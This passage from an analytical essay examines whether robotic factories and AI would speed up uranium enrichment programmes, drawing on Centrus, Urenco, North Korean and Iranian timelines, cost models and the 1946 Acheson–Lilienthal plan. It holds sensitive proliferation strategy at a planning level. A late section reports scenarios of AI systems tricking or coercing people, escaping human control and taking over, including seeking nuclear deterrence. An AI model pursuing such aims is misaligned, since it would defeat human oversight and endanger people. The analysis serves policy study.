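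Accidents would also remain possible. In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, put too much uranium solution into one tank and started a chain reaction, which killed two of them. Robots would have spared the workers, and good AI supervision might have prevented the mistake. But if AI made a similar error in an unfamiliar plant, it could still contaminate the building and stop production. An accident large enough to release radioactivity could also reveal the plant to other governments.

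Waste is another problem. Japan is running out of room for its used fuel and has no workable plan for permanent disposal, according to the Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). Reprocessing does not solve this, since Japan has not chosen a site for the highly radioactive waste from Rokkasho either, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). A weapons programme can postpone disposal for decades, but it can't ignore the waste. At Mayak in 1957, the cooling system on a waste tank failed, and the tank exploded and contaminated a large area.

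### Plutonium or uranium?

General-purpose robotic factories would remove more of the obstacles to enriching uranium than to separating plutonium. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of precise, nearly identical machines, the kind of product such factories would be meant to make, and it starts from natural uranium, which is only weakly radioactive. Reprocessing needs fewer precision parts, and engineers had worked out how to keep people away from the fuel before the first bomb was built.

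An actor that has factories but no reactor would more plausibly choose enrichment, despite the difficulty of rotors and their materials. To get plutonium, it would have to build a conspicuous reactor and then a second plant to process the fuel.

A state with a large stock of used fuel has already done the slow part for civilian reasons, and the GAO thought in 1978 that many such countries could manage the rest. A small reprocessing plant might be quicker than thousands of centrifuges, and robots would make it somewhat easier to staff and repair. The state would still have to take fuel that inspectors were monitoring, and after that its lead would depend on how quickly it could get the plant running.

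## How much sooner could a plant be built and running, and would energy limit it?

An enrichment project has five main stages: designing the centrifuges and the plant, preparing the site and constructing the building, making the equipment, installing it, and commissioning the plant. Robots would speed up some of these stages far more than others.

| Stage | What it mostly waits on | What could shorten it |
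|---|---|---|
| Design | Prototype tests and corrections | Better engineering judgement, or an existing design |
| Site work | Labour and heavy machinery, but also hardening concrete and, underground, digging | Robots that work day and night |
| Equipment manufacture | Labour, machine tools and special materials | More factories |
| Installation | Skilled labour in a limited space | Robots, up to the point where they get in each other's way |
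| Commissioning | Tests that need running time, and mistakes from earlier stages | Fewer mistakes and quicker diagnosis |

The boundaries between the stages are blurred. What looks like slow commissioning is often bad manufacturing that nobody noticed until the machines ran.

### How much a partial speed-up saves

Suppose that each stage starts when the one before it ends. If stage *i* takes *tᵢ* months today and new technology makes it *sᵢ* times as fast, the total time is

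T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … = Σ (tᵢ / sᵢ)

For example, a plant with a finished design might need 27 months of building and manufacture and 9 months of commissioning, for a total of 36 months. If robots do the building and manufacture five times as fast and commissioning stays the same, the total is 27/5 + 9 = 14.4 months, so the whole project is only 2.5 times as fast. Even if building and manufacture took no time, the project would still need 9 months. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that can be divided among them.

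Once the factories are fast, speeding them up further saves little more time. Robots that worked ten times as fast instead of five times would save another 2.7 months, while halving the commissioning time would save 4.5 months.

The fivefold figure is invented, but it isn't far beyond what people can do. Denain and Rivière estimate that China can already build a robot factory about three or four times as fast as most Western countries.

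A programme without a centrifuge design would gain less from fast factories. If it needed two years to develop a simple machine, which is Kemp's average, the project would take 60 months by hand and 38.4 months with the same robots, only 1.6 times as fast. AI that halved the design and commissioning times would cut the project to 43.5 months without robots and 21.9 months with them. For a beginner, engineering skill from AI could save about three quarters as much time as the robots' labour.

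### Parallel work, repeated work and copies

Builders rarely wait for one stage to end before they start the next. Suppose the 27 months consist of 10 for the site, 12 for manufacture and 5 for installation. If a factory makes the centrifuges while crews prepare the site, only the longer of those two stages counts, and the project takes 12 + 5 + 9 = 26 months without robots. With robots five times as fast, it takes 2.4 + 1 + 9 = 12.4 months. The robots now make the project only 2.1 times as fast, because overlapping the stages has already saved some of the time they would have saved.

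Doing everything at once is risky with an unproven machine, because a factory may make thousands of copies of a flawed part before the first cascade reveals the flaw. Cheap robot labour would make that waste less expensive, so the owner of a robotic factory could overlap more of the work than earlier programmes did.

Mistakes can delay a plant more than slow machinery does. A hypothetical team that needs three rounds to get its centrifuges right, each with three months of manufacture by hand and three of testing, would take 18 months. Manufacturing five times as fast would cut that to 10.8 months, but getting everything right in the first round at the old speed would cut it to six. Testing more machines side by side would also save some time.

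Copying a proven plant avoids most of the repeated rounds. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, started a small demonstration cascade in Piketon, Ohio, in October 2023. According to World Nuclear News' *Enrichment operations start at US HALEU plant*, the company said it could have a full-scale cascade running about 42 months after securing funding, a second six months later, and then another every two months. On that schedule ten cascades would take about 64 months, and even if robots could make the last nine instantly, the project would still take about 42.

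Centrus was looking for money and customers when it gave those figures, so they may be optimistic. But the first cascade would plausibly take far longer than the rest, because the company has to set up factories and suppliers for it that the later ones can also use.

### What Centrus's schedule includes

Centrus has since found much of its funding. World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note* reports that the company began making centrifuges in December 2025 for new capacity expected in 2029. It won a $900 million federal award the following month. Forty-two months from the award would be July 2029, so the company is roughly keeping to its earlier estimate.

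These three to four years follow a long period of development. Physics Today's *Centrus keeps contract to produce high-assay low-enriched uranium* reports that Centrus says it spent $3 billion of its own money on its centrifuges over several decades. The government also put $270 million into a 120-centrifuge pilot plant, which the company later scrapped. An earlier test plant got its licence in 2004 and started running in 2006, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Centrus Energy Corp./American Centrifuge Operating, LLC (formerly USEC Inc.) Gas Centrifuge Enrichment*. Anyone trying to match the 42 months would need to start with a working centrifuge.

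Centrus's demonstration cascade, which has only 16 centrifuges, shows how slow the final steps can be. Centrus began building it in 2019. By late 2022, the US Department of Energy said that only the final steps of assembly and a readiness review remained before start-up, but enrichment began nearly a year later. Some of that time went on regulatory approval, which a military programme could skip. But after the regulator gave its main approval in June 2023, Centrus spent about four more months on final tests and other preparations.

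A shortage of simple equipment can delay even a working plant. Centrus got six extra months to deliver its first large batch of uranium because of a shortage of storage cylinders, which the government was supposed to supply, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Centrus’ first HALEU batch will take 6 months longer* (2024). Centrus completed the batch in 2025, six years after the original award, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026).

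Centrus is also an early test of AI in this industry. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with the software company Palantir, whose system gathers data from the project and its suppliers. *Centrus and Palantir partner on US uranium enrichment* (Camacho, 2026) quotes a Centrus executive as saying that "our paper-based processes were too slow". The company said the work had already identified nearly $300 million in potential savings. However, POWER's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* attributes the savings to all of Centrus's partnerships, including those with two construction firms, so Palantir's share is unclear. Centrus's chief executive says the software also shortens lead times across hundreds of suppliers.

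The company has not published how many months it expects to save. Its target date for its first new capacity was 2029 before the partnership and was still 2029 in July 2026. It may be keeping the saved time as a margin, or the savings may be mostly in money. Palantir's software helps people manage a supply chain, which is a much smaller change than robots doing the manufacturing.

### What Urenco is waiting for

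Urenco, the European company whose early designs A. Q. Khan stole, runs the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in New Mexico. In June 2026 it announced another plant on the same site. POWER's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* reports that construction should begin in 2029, the first cascades should start producing in 2032, and the last of up to 24 should be in place in 2036.

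The ten years from announcement to completion overstate how long an enrichment plant takes to build. The first three pass before construction starts. Licensing doesn't explain this wait, because the site is already licensed for more capacity than Urenco plans to install. Urenco says it matches capacity to signed long-term contracts. It also intends to spread installing centrifuges in its various countries over a decade, which gives its factories time to expand. The four years from 2032 to 2036 are therefore partly a commercial choice.

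That leaves about three years between breaking ground and first production. Urenco's first American plant took about four, from 2006 to 2010. Adding to a working plant is quicker. Urenco, which already had the site, staff and machine design, started new cascades in New Mexico in May, September and December 2025 and in March 2026, and American Nuclear Society's *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* reports a fifth.

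Licensing takes time for a company starting on a new site. The French company Orano applied in March 2026 to build an enrichment plant in Tennessee, and the American regulator accepted the application in May for an accelerated review, with a decision due by the end of April 2027. A government building a plant for weapons would not need a licence, a bank loan or a customer, but it would usually lack Urenco's experience and might have to work around sanctions or the threat of attack.

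The commercial plants are also much bigger than a weapons programme needs. Each of Urenco's 24 planned cascades would average about 87,500 separative work units a year. By Iran Watch's figures, all of Iran's 22,000 declared centrifuges had a combined capacity of roughly 71,000 to 95,000 in May 2025. The relevant date for a small state is therefore Urenco's date for first production, rather than its date for completing the plant. Such a state also wouldn't need most of the extra output that robots could provide.

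### Faster and slower governments

North Korea is the best-known example of quick work. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed American visitors, including the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker, a modern centrifuge hall at its Yongbyon nuclear site, which the hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors had known the building as a fuel factory, so North Korea had fitted out the hall in at most 19 months.

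Hecker thought that North Korea must have been working on centrifuges elsewhere for much longer. The 19 months therefore cover installation and perhaps some commissioning, with little or no design and an unknown amount of manufacture. Satellite images showed that North Korea had doubled the size of the hall by 2013, and it extended the building again in 2021. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled North Korea's other suspected enrichment site.

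Iran has often been slower. Its centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz, its main enrichment site, reportedly took six years to build and opened in 2018. It was only a workshop, but Iran had little reason to hurry for part of that time because of the 2015 nuclear deal. Saboteurs wrecked it in July 2020. Iran then announced an underground replacement near Natanz, at a site analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

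Iran could act much faster when it had a building ready. After a drone attack on its centrifuge parts factory at Karaj in June 2021, it moved the work to Isfahan, another nuclear site. The IAEA reported the move in late January 2022, about seven months after the attack, according to Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*.

| Project | Time | What else affected it |
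|---|---|---|
| Urenco's first American plant | About 4 years to first production | Civilian regulation and finance |
| Urenco's next American plant | 3 years planned to first production, 4 more to completion | Customers' orders |
| Centrus's demonstration cascade | About 4 years for 16 machines | Regulatory approval and government funding in stages |
| Centrus's expansion | 3 to 4 years planned | A new supply chain |
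| First known hall at Yongbyon | At most 19 months to fit out | An existing building, and perhaps existing machines |
| Natanz assembly centre | Reportedly 6 years | The 2015 nuclear deal |
| Pickaxe Mountain | 6 years so far | Tunnelling, war and an uncertain purpose |

Urenco's next plant will take seven years to complete, partly because Urenco is timing its construction to match customers' orders. The next longest times in the table are for an assembly workshop and a tunnel complex, which are mechanically much simpler than an enrichment plant. Politics and digging can therefore take longer than precision engineering. Robots could help with the digging, but they would not have changed when Iran needed the workshop.

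### Iran since June 2025

Iran's attempt to recover from the bombing of its nuclear sites has so far shown very little about how fast a country that already knows how to make centrifuges can rebuild, because inspectors cannot see most of what Iran is doing.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, and hit the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Albright and Faragasso judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed the enrichment programme, though Iran might still have its enriched uranium and centrifuges it had not yet installed. According to a US military assessment reported in the Otago Daily Times' *Is Tehran actually holding any cards?*, the strikes probably set Iran back by only one or two years.

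Bombing also killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, according to an Israeli ambassador cited in CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. CSIS argues that their practical skill would be hard to replace. It also argues that whether Iran rebuilds is ultimately a political decision. If so, a lack of early construction is poor evidence of how quickly Iran could build.

Iran did little construction at first. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, reports that satellite images from autumn 2025 showed virtually no effort to restore the bombed sites. Work continued at Pickaxe Mountain, which the June strikes had not targeted. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, thought construction there was in its late stages that September but had not accelerated. They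 saw no sign that Iran could quickly rebuild what it had lost.

Later reports were mixed. In February 2026 the IAEA saw activity at Natanz and at Fordow, Iran's other main enrichment site, but could not tell its purpose, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February and damaged the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain the previous autumn. By September construction there had surged, but a CSIS study of six years of images suggested the site might not yet be able to enrich uranium, according to Iran International's *Construction surges at suspected Iran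 nuclear site* (2026).

These reports are compatible, because Iran could have stored surviving centrifuges in a mountain that has no working plant. But the claim about the centrifuges comes from the intelligence service of a country at war with Iran, and images of tunnel entrances cannot confirm or refute it.

Another plant is even harder to assess. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they never went. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but inspectors have not been able to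 check.

The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), says that since the 2025 strikes the agency has been unable to establish where Iran's enriched uranium is, how much remains, or whether Iran has stopped enriching. The agency lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in 2021, so it also doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is making more. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in early June, but they had visited none of Iran's other declared nuclear sites in the previous three months.

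Nobody outside Iran can therefore tell whether it has rebuilt an enrichment plant. The 17 months between the June 2025 strikes and the November 2026 report also do not measure how hard rebuilding is, because Iran may have been unable to rebuild or may have decided that a new plant would only attract more bombs. Murphy's *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) adds that before the strikes the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, so even Iran's aim is uncertain.

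Robotic factories could still shorten the delay such an attack causes. If strikes would otherwise set a programme back one to two years, and robots made rebuilding 2.5 times as fast, as in the example above, the delay would fall to about five to ten months. This assumes that the factories survive and that the delay is technical. A government that had lost its best engineers might gain more from AI that could commission the new machines than from robots that could make them.

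### Electricity for a centrifuge plant

Enrichment once needed enormous amounts of power. Oak Ridge and the large American plants that followed it used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium in gas form through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, but the gas has to be compressed again and again. Diffusion takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, compared with about 50 for a modern centrifuge plant.

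Urenco's plant in New Mexico can produce 4.3 million units a year. At 50 kilowatt-hours each, it would draw about 25 megawatts on average. A diffusion plant of the same capacity would need nearly 1,200 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor generates. In France, the old diffusion plant at Tricastin could use most of the output of the four reactors beside it. The centrifuge plant that replaced it has a capacity of 7.5 million units a year, according to POWER, and by the same arithmetic needs about 43 megawatts.

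Enriching uranium with centrifuges takes much less electricity than ordinary heavy industry. An aluminium smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year needs about 400 megawatts, and many new AI data centres need over 100. At Urenco's efficiency, all of Iran's declared centrifuges in May 2025 would have used less than half a megawatt, based on the lower estimates of their capacity. Iran's machines were certainly less efficient, but even with five times the electricity per unit of enrichment, they would have needed about 2 megawatts, roughly what a large hospital uses. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $1.8 million a year.

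Power is therefore a weak limit on a small centrifuge plant. Anyone with enough electricity to run a general-purpose factory could almost certainly run the centrifuges too. Energy could slow the growth of robotic industry as a whole, but a single plant would barely add to the demand. A government could not rely on rationing electricity to stop one. However, a programme that had to fall back on diffusion would face a real energy problem.

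The power supply does have to be steady. In June 2025 Israel hit the substation, the main power building and the back-up generators at Natanz. Grossi said the sudden loss of power had probably severely damaged or destroyed the centrifuges, according to Reuters (2025). Rodgers found that Iran had still not replaced the transformers and generators by that autumn. These are ordinary industrial equipment, which a country able to make thousands of new centrifuges would have little trouble making or buying.

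## Who would gain the capability: firms, small states or AI systems?

Labour and electricity needs would do little to stop an owner of capable robotic factories from running a small centrifuge plant. But few governments, companies or armed groups are likely to own such factories soon, and most would have no use for the plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats a threat as intent multiplied by capability. Multiplying makes sense because good factories pose no danger in the hands of a government that doesn't want the bomb, and even a fanatical group can't build a plant without them. Robots would mainly raise capability, and much more for some actors than for others.

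### Ordering, owning and controlling

A customer of a robotic factory gets only what the owner agrees to make. The owner sees the drawings and can refuse or report the job. Even if the owner fills the order, the customer receives only boxes of parts, as Libya did.

The owner of a robotic factory can choose what it makes and keep trying until the parts are good. But a government that imports one may still depend on the maker for spare controllers, software updates and AI models that run in a data centre abroad. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken about $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, but that someone had locked it remotely. Chinese companies now ship nearly all the world's humanoid robots, so most countries would start out relying on foreign software.

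Whoever controls the software can direct machines that belong to someone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people could seize an automated army through a hidden backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyberattack. Automated factories would have the same weakness. But hijacking someone else's machines is a poor way to build a centrifuge plant, because the work takes many months and the owner could notice what the machines are making. Full capability therefore requires control of the factory, its software and the land it stands on.

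### When the cost falls

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how a dangerous capability spreads. Each actor weighs the capability's value to it against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worthwhile, even if nobody values it more than before and no rule has changed. The gap between the number who want access and the number governments are willing to allow then widens, and keeping the rest out may eventually take more effort than governments can sustain.

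Sytsma's model is about AI capabilities, which get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. It applies to enrichment only by analogy, but a small example shows what it implies. Suppose ten governments value having their own enrichment plant at $5,000 million, $2,000 million, $900 million, $500 million, $300 million, $180 million, $90 million, $50 million, $30 million and $10 million. The valuations and costs are invented. The table shows how many governments would value a plant at more than it costs them, first if the plant is the only expense and then if each government also expects to lose $250 million through sanctions, lost trade and the risk of attack.

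| | Plant costs $400 million | Plant costs $40 million | Plant costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political cost | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Political cost of $250 million | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If robots make the plant ten times cheaper, the number of interested governments rises from four to eight when building it has no political consequences. With those consequences, the number rises only from three to five, and it would stay at five even if the plant were free. Robots can't reduce the harm from being sanctioned or bombed, except perhaps by shortening the time in which an attack could stop the project.

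The example also illustrates Sytsma's point that measures such as export controls mostly affect actors for whom the decision is close. Adding $20 million to the $40 million plant and the political cost would deter the government that values a plant at $300 million, but not the one that values it at $5 billion. Sytsma concludes that such controls gain a limited amount of time. Governments should use it to protect the particular inputs needed to turn a general capability into a harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the capability has become common. For enrichment, they would include uranium and rotor materials.

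In practice, the value governments place on an enrichment plant would change as costs fell, because one government's decision to build could make a plant more valuable to its neighbours. In 2018 Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. The political consequences of having a plant also vary. Japan has faced almost none over its inspected enrichment plant, while Iran has lost far more than its machines could plausibly have cost.

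### How much of the manufacturing cost would remain?

The LessWrong essay on AI and cheap weapons is more reassuring, because it treats the physical demands of enrichment as irreducible. It contrasts nuclear weapons with biological ones, for which expertise is the main obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, but it grew a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax because its members did not understand what they had. An AI that supplied the missing knowledge would remove most of that obstacle.

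Robots would lower the physical cost of a nuclear programme, because much of the price of a machine or building is the wages of the people who made it and its parts. The size of the fall would depend on which inputs stayed expensive. If labour and machinery made up 70 per cent of the cost of a $400 million plant and became ten times cheaper, while the other 30 per cent stayed the same, the plant would cost $28 million + $120 million = $148 million. In the invented example without political costs, six governments would want one at that price, compared with eight at $40 million. Reaching $40 million would require nearly every input to become cheap, including the special materials.

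The manufacturing cost can therefore fall, but several of the remaining obstacles have little to do with price. Many companies could afford the natural uranium for a small weapons programme, which would cost a few million dollars on the open market, but they would struggle to find a supplier who would deliver it without safeguards. A plant also needs land and a long period without interference, and cheaper robots would not make either easier to obtain. The essay's conclusion therefore holds for small groups even if robots make manufacturing cheap, but it is much weaker for governments, which already have territory and sometimes their own uranium.

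### What each actor would still lack

| Actor | Missing today | What robots could supply | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large industrial state | Usually only the decision | More output | Relations with allies and rivals |
| Small state | Skilled people, precision industry, often good management | Labour, parts and much of the engineering | Uranium, special materials, exposure to attack |
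| Company | Permission, uranium and a reason | A plant, if it owns the right factories | Dependence on a host government |
| Armed group | Almost everything | Parts, if someone will make them | Territory, secrecy, uranium and time |
| AI system acting alone | Machines and materials under its control | The machines | Power, chips, supplies and a reason to prefer nuclear weapons |

Large industrial states need robots least for this, because most either have nuclear weapons or could make fissile material with their existing industry. Forethought worries that if the world's industrial base became a thousand times larger, the existing nuclear powers could expand their arsenals by a similar factor, which would make a catastrophic nuclear winter much more likely after a war.

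Political decisions, rather than industrial capacity, seem to have limited nuclear arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Since then, the number has fallen by more than four fifths, while the world economy has roughly tripled. Governments decided they had enough warheads and signed treaties to reduce their stockpiles. They could reverse that decision, and a government with automated industry could then expand its arsenal much faster than was possible in the Cold War.

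A government might build more nuclear weapons if it feared that its existing ones might no longer survive a first strike. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes this possible motive. In a chapter of the collection, however, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably destroy another country's nuclear forces or provide a perfect missile defence.

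Small states would gain the most, and some would have a strong motive to build nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons, it would be nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, even by enemies with much larger economies. If robots made a few countries enormously richer and better armed, the countries left behind would have more reason to want the same protection.

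Robotic industry might also offer small states a substitute for nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists observes that some regional and middle powers see AI as a way to offset conventional weakness. An automated factory could make drones long before anyone could convert it to produce fissile material. Drones might be enough for a country worried about a neighbour of similar size, but they would be less reassuring against a nuclear-armed power with far more factories.

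A small state is most vulnerable after others learn of its plans and before it has a weapon. In a chapter on attacks on AI projects in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about a rival's progress can matter more than the truth. The same applies here. If rivals believed that robotic factories could produce a centrifuge plant within months, they might attack early, on weaker evidence, or bomb the factories themselves. Gaining the capability could therefore make a small state less safe.

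### Companies and armed groups

Urenco, a company owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German power companies, already enriches uranium under licence and inspection. A robotics company that owned some of the world's best factories might be technically more capable than many states. But its buildings, bank accounts and staff would be in some government's territory, and that government could shut it down. It would also have little to gain from enriching uranium for weapons, since nobody could legally buy the uranium for that use and the company's customers would leave.

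A company would more plausibly help somebody else. In the early 2000s, a Malaysian engineering company made centrifuge parts that the Khan network shipped to Libya. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Robotic factories that accept thousands of unfamiliar orders could make that mistake more often.

Forethought raises the more extreme possibility that a company at the technological frontier could quickly build an automated army. Such a company might be able to resist its host government, and would then need nobody's permission to act. But by then it would effectively be a state, and its robot army would be the more urgent danger. It might later want nuclear weapons for the same reason North Korea does.

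Armed groups would gain least. Aum Shinrikyo looked into nuclear weapons and in 1993 bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium there, but it never came close to making fissile material. Islamic State governed several million people in Iraq and Syria for about three years but is not known to have started an enrichment programme. It had territory and money, but its enemies bombed it almost continuously, which would have made a plant very hard to build and run.

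In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon is somewhat more worried. He thinks advanced AI might begin to give groups as well as states wider access to nuclear, or at least radiological, capabilities. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they need no enrichment plant. Fearon is mainly concerned about biological and chemical weapons, and he emphasises elsewhere in the chapter that a brilliant design still needs factories and production processes. Anyone who could get the robots would gain some of these. But a group that could obtain a robotic factory and defend it long enough to enrich uranium would have had easier ways to cause mass casualties well before then.

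### AI systems

An AI that runs a centrifuge plant on its owner's orders is not a separate actor, but it could make its owner more capable by replacing people who might object. Forethought points out that even dictators have needed supporters who could desert them, and that an automated army or bureaucracy would remove this check. A nuclear programme also depends on skilled staff, any of whom might refuse to work, defect or reveal the programme.

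According to the Federation of American Scientists, the concern that an AI could act without human direction comes from people who expect AI to become an autonomous power, with its own goals and capabilities beyond human control. In some scenarios, an AI tricks or coerces people into building what it needs. In others, owners hand over factory management one decision at a time because the AI does it better, until no person could take it back. Mueller, however, thinks an AI is unlikely, at least in the near term, to gain control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, and that people could prevent this.

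One objection is that such a system would need working supply chains before it could do anything on an industrial scale. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself after every human had died. It would have to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and robots it depends on. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient by early 2036. She adds that an AI capable of all this work might still not be in a position to do it, if people had kept some of the jobs for themselves.

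The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent and gives a median of 50 years. Lee describes a company whose simple delivery robots worked well six years earlier and seemed about to be everywhere, but are still uncommon. He also thinks that robots may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, so a mine in Chile with one task that robots can't do would need someone there to do it. Cotra replies that robots mainly lack intelligence, which is improving quickly, and that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on whatever skills hold back chip production.

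Their disagreement matters less for enrichment than it seems, because an AI would not need to be self-sufficient to run one plant. It could use chips that people had already made and buy electricity and steel as any company does. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything, although he hopes people would not put up with it. The supply-chain objection, though strong against an AI trying to outlive humanity, is therefore weak against one that needs a factory and some deliveries for two or three years. Such an AI would still need people not to notice what it was doing, or not to object.

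A stronger objection is that an AI hostile to people would have easier ways to harm them than nuclear weapons. It could attack computer networks, spread propaganda or help someone make a biological weapon, all without an enrichment plant. Nuclear explosions would also destroy power stations and data centres that the AI needed. If it took control of a country that had nuclear weapons, it might gain access to them without making fissile material.

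The exception is an AI that controlled territory and wanted to deter an attack on it. Its data centres and power supplies would be fixed targets, and a nuclear arsenal might protect them as North Korea's protects its government. But an AI would have this reason to want nuclear weapons only after it had gained a great deal of power by other means, so a secret centrifuge plant as an AI's first step towards power is one of the less plausible versions of the scenario.

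### Able but unwilling

If more actors gained the capability, the number of nuclear powers would not rise in proportion. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and that only ten of them acquired arsenals. The Singapore institute RSIS (2026) lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that enrich uranium today without intending to make weapons.

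The figure of 31 is high because it includes countries that had only small laboratory facilities. But the ratio of ten to 31 overstates how often capable countries have built weapons in recent decades, because six of the ten probably had theirs by 1970, when the NPT came into force. Of the other 25 countries, only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built weapons later, and South Africa has since dismantled its arsenal. If robots made 30 more countries capable and they behaved like those 25, about five would build weapons.

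Countries that gain the capability through robots might not behave like those that gained it earlier. Many of the earlier countries were rich, had powerful allies, or wanted enrichment for their power stations. The new ones are more likely to be countries that could not manage the technology before, and some may have wanted the bomb all along. Allison and Herzog expect AI to affect willingness as well as opportunity, since governments once put off by the difficulty may start to think a weapon is within reach. But if a country never tried because it felt safe, cheaper machines would give it no new reason to try.

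A government can also build enrichment or reprocessing plants openly for civilian purposes and keep the option of making weapons without having decided to make them (Carlson 2022). Specialists call this nuclear latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that countries with this capability are less likely to be targets in military disputes, though they may be safer partly because they tend to be rich and well connected. If latency does deter attacks, some governments would want these plants even if they had no interest in building weapons.

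Faster construction could make a government either more or less likely to end up with a plant. If a plant takes three years to build, a worried government has to start well before it knows whether it will need one. If robots could build the plant in one year, the government could wait, and it wouldn't build the plant if the threat faded in the meantime. But if the threat got worse, other countries would have less time to talk the government out of building.

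## Could the ownership and use of automated factories be controlled?

*Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that export controls weaken once a country can make controlled parts at home. If automated factories could make most of a centrifuge plant, governments would have to look at the factories, their software, and their owners.

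Some export controls already depend on who owns a company. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to any firm at least half owned by companies on certain US blacklists (University of Liège, 2025). That November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China, which suggests that governments can bargain away rules about owners as easily as rules about goods.

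### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants how to stop countries from using atomic energy for bombs. They included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric and Monsanto. About seven weeks later, the consultants concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that a ban enforced only by inspectors would fail. The report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee they advised, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

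The consultants' main reason was rivalry between countries. As long as each country could run plants that were easy to convert to making bombs, each would fear that the others were cheating, and the consultants thought no inspectorate could cope with that pressure. Inspection would also be difficult in practice. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines and plants for most of the process, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant of the type at Oak Ridge would need 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the plant as well as its operators did, question people of every rank, and see industrial secrets. The work would also be too dreary to attract good staff. An agency that only policed would fall behind the technology, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a kind of factory they had never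 heard of.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry: uranium mines, enrichment plants, plutonium production and research on nuclear explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors, with a licence and light supervision. The Authority would continue to revise which work counted as dangerous as the technology changed.

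The consultants hoped that international ownership would remove the rivalry between countries. It would also have made violations much easier to recognise. When countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to establish what the uranium is for. The consultants wanted only the Authority to be allowed to mine it, so that anyone else's mine would be a "red light", a violation whatever its purpose.

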